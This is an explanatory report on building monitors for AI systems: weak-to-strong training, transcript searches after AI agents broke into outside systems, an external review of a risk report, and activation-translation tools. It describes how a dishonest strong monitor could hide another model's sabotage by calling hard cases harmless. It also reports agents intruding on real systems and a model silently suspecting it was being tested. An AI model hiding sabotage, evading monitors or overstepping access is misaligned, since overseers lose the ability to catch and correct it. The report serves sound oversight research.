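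*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) helps explain how a student can outperform its teacher. It proves that, for tasks of predicting a number, the student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount of disagreement between them. The proof assumes, among other things, that the student can represent the right answer.

Suppose two parcels weigh 3 kilograms each, and the student knows that they weigh the same but not how much. The teacher labels them 5 and 3. The student has to give both the same weight, so it answers 4, the closest fit to the labels. The teacher's average squared error is (4 + 0)/2 = 2, and the student's is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The improvement of 1 equals the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's labels. The student's existing knowledge can correct only errors that conflict with it, so if the teacher labels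 both parcels 5, the student will also answer 5 and gain nothing.

Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their teachers' errors, though larger students copied fewer. To reduce copying, the researchers rewarded students for being confident in their own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training in steps through models of intermediate size helped on chess, but only slightly on language tasks and not at all on chatbot answers.

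Later results with this method were less consistent. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), with the small model GPT-2 as the teacher, the confidence method recovered 61% of the gap on one set of questions, 27% on another and −11% on a third, where the student did worse than its teacher. The paper's own method, which first estimates which questions the strong model can already answer, recovered 65%, 35% and 15%.

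An operator could build a monitor this way by having a trusted weak model label transcripts as harmful or harmless, then training a strong model on the labels. If the strong model learned to detect harm without copying the weak model's mistakes, the operator would have a monitor about as capable as the model it monitors. Burns and colleagues hoped such methods might eventually produce superhuman safety classifiers.

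That plan depends on the strong model's honesty. Burns and colleagues used models that had only learned to predict text, and nothing in the tasks gave them an incentive to mislabel examples. A dishonest strong model could hide another model's sabotage by agreeing with its teacher on simple cases and calling the difficult ones harmless. Those disagreements would look just like the ones that make the method work, and rewarding confidence could reinforce them. The researchers could tell good disagreements from bad ones because they had the correct answers, which an operator would lack for transcripts that no trusted person or model can judge.

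Burns and colleagues give two other reasons why their results may look better than future ones. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what human supervisors would say, so they could imitate human errors more easily. The models in the study had also been trained on a lot of human-level work, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out.

### Monitors in use in 2026

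A monitor can also fail because nobody runs it or because it reads the wrong transcripts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's statement that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity but was not running.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents. The search missed a fourth because the company had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

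Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages, much like its jailbreak filter. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity. This is some evidence that the search works, though four cases are too few to measure its miss rate. A search with an independent 20% chance of missing each incident would still find all four 41% of the time.

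METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published a broader assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It examines Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers monitors that review transcripts afterward and classifiers that block actions. The report says catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated if it comes from misalignment Anthropic already knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it comes from unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere.

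Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. If safety depends mainly on limited ability, the argument for it weakens as models improve and a fixed monitor falls further behind.

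Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors that do not depend on what a model writes. One method, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses two additional copies of the model to translate its internal activations into ordinary text. One copy writes an explanation of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Nobody has a correct explanation to compare with, so training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

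In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the explanations suggested that 16% of the time Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this down. In another experiment, an automated investigator had to find a deliberately misaligned model's hidden motivation without seeing the training data behind it. The investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with these explanations and less than 3% with other tools.

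However, the explanations sometimes describe details that are not in the transcript, and a false claim about the model's thinking would be harder to check than one about the text. The method also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it translates, so in May 2026 Anthropic considered it impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training.

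By December, monitors that Anthropic ran in production were using tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, according to Lindsey. His team did not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They could help a weak monitor by describing in plain text thoughts that the stronger model never wrote down. But in the method Anthropic described in May, the translator is a copy of the stronger model, so the weak monitor would rely on a model as capable as the one it watches.
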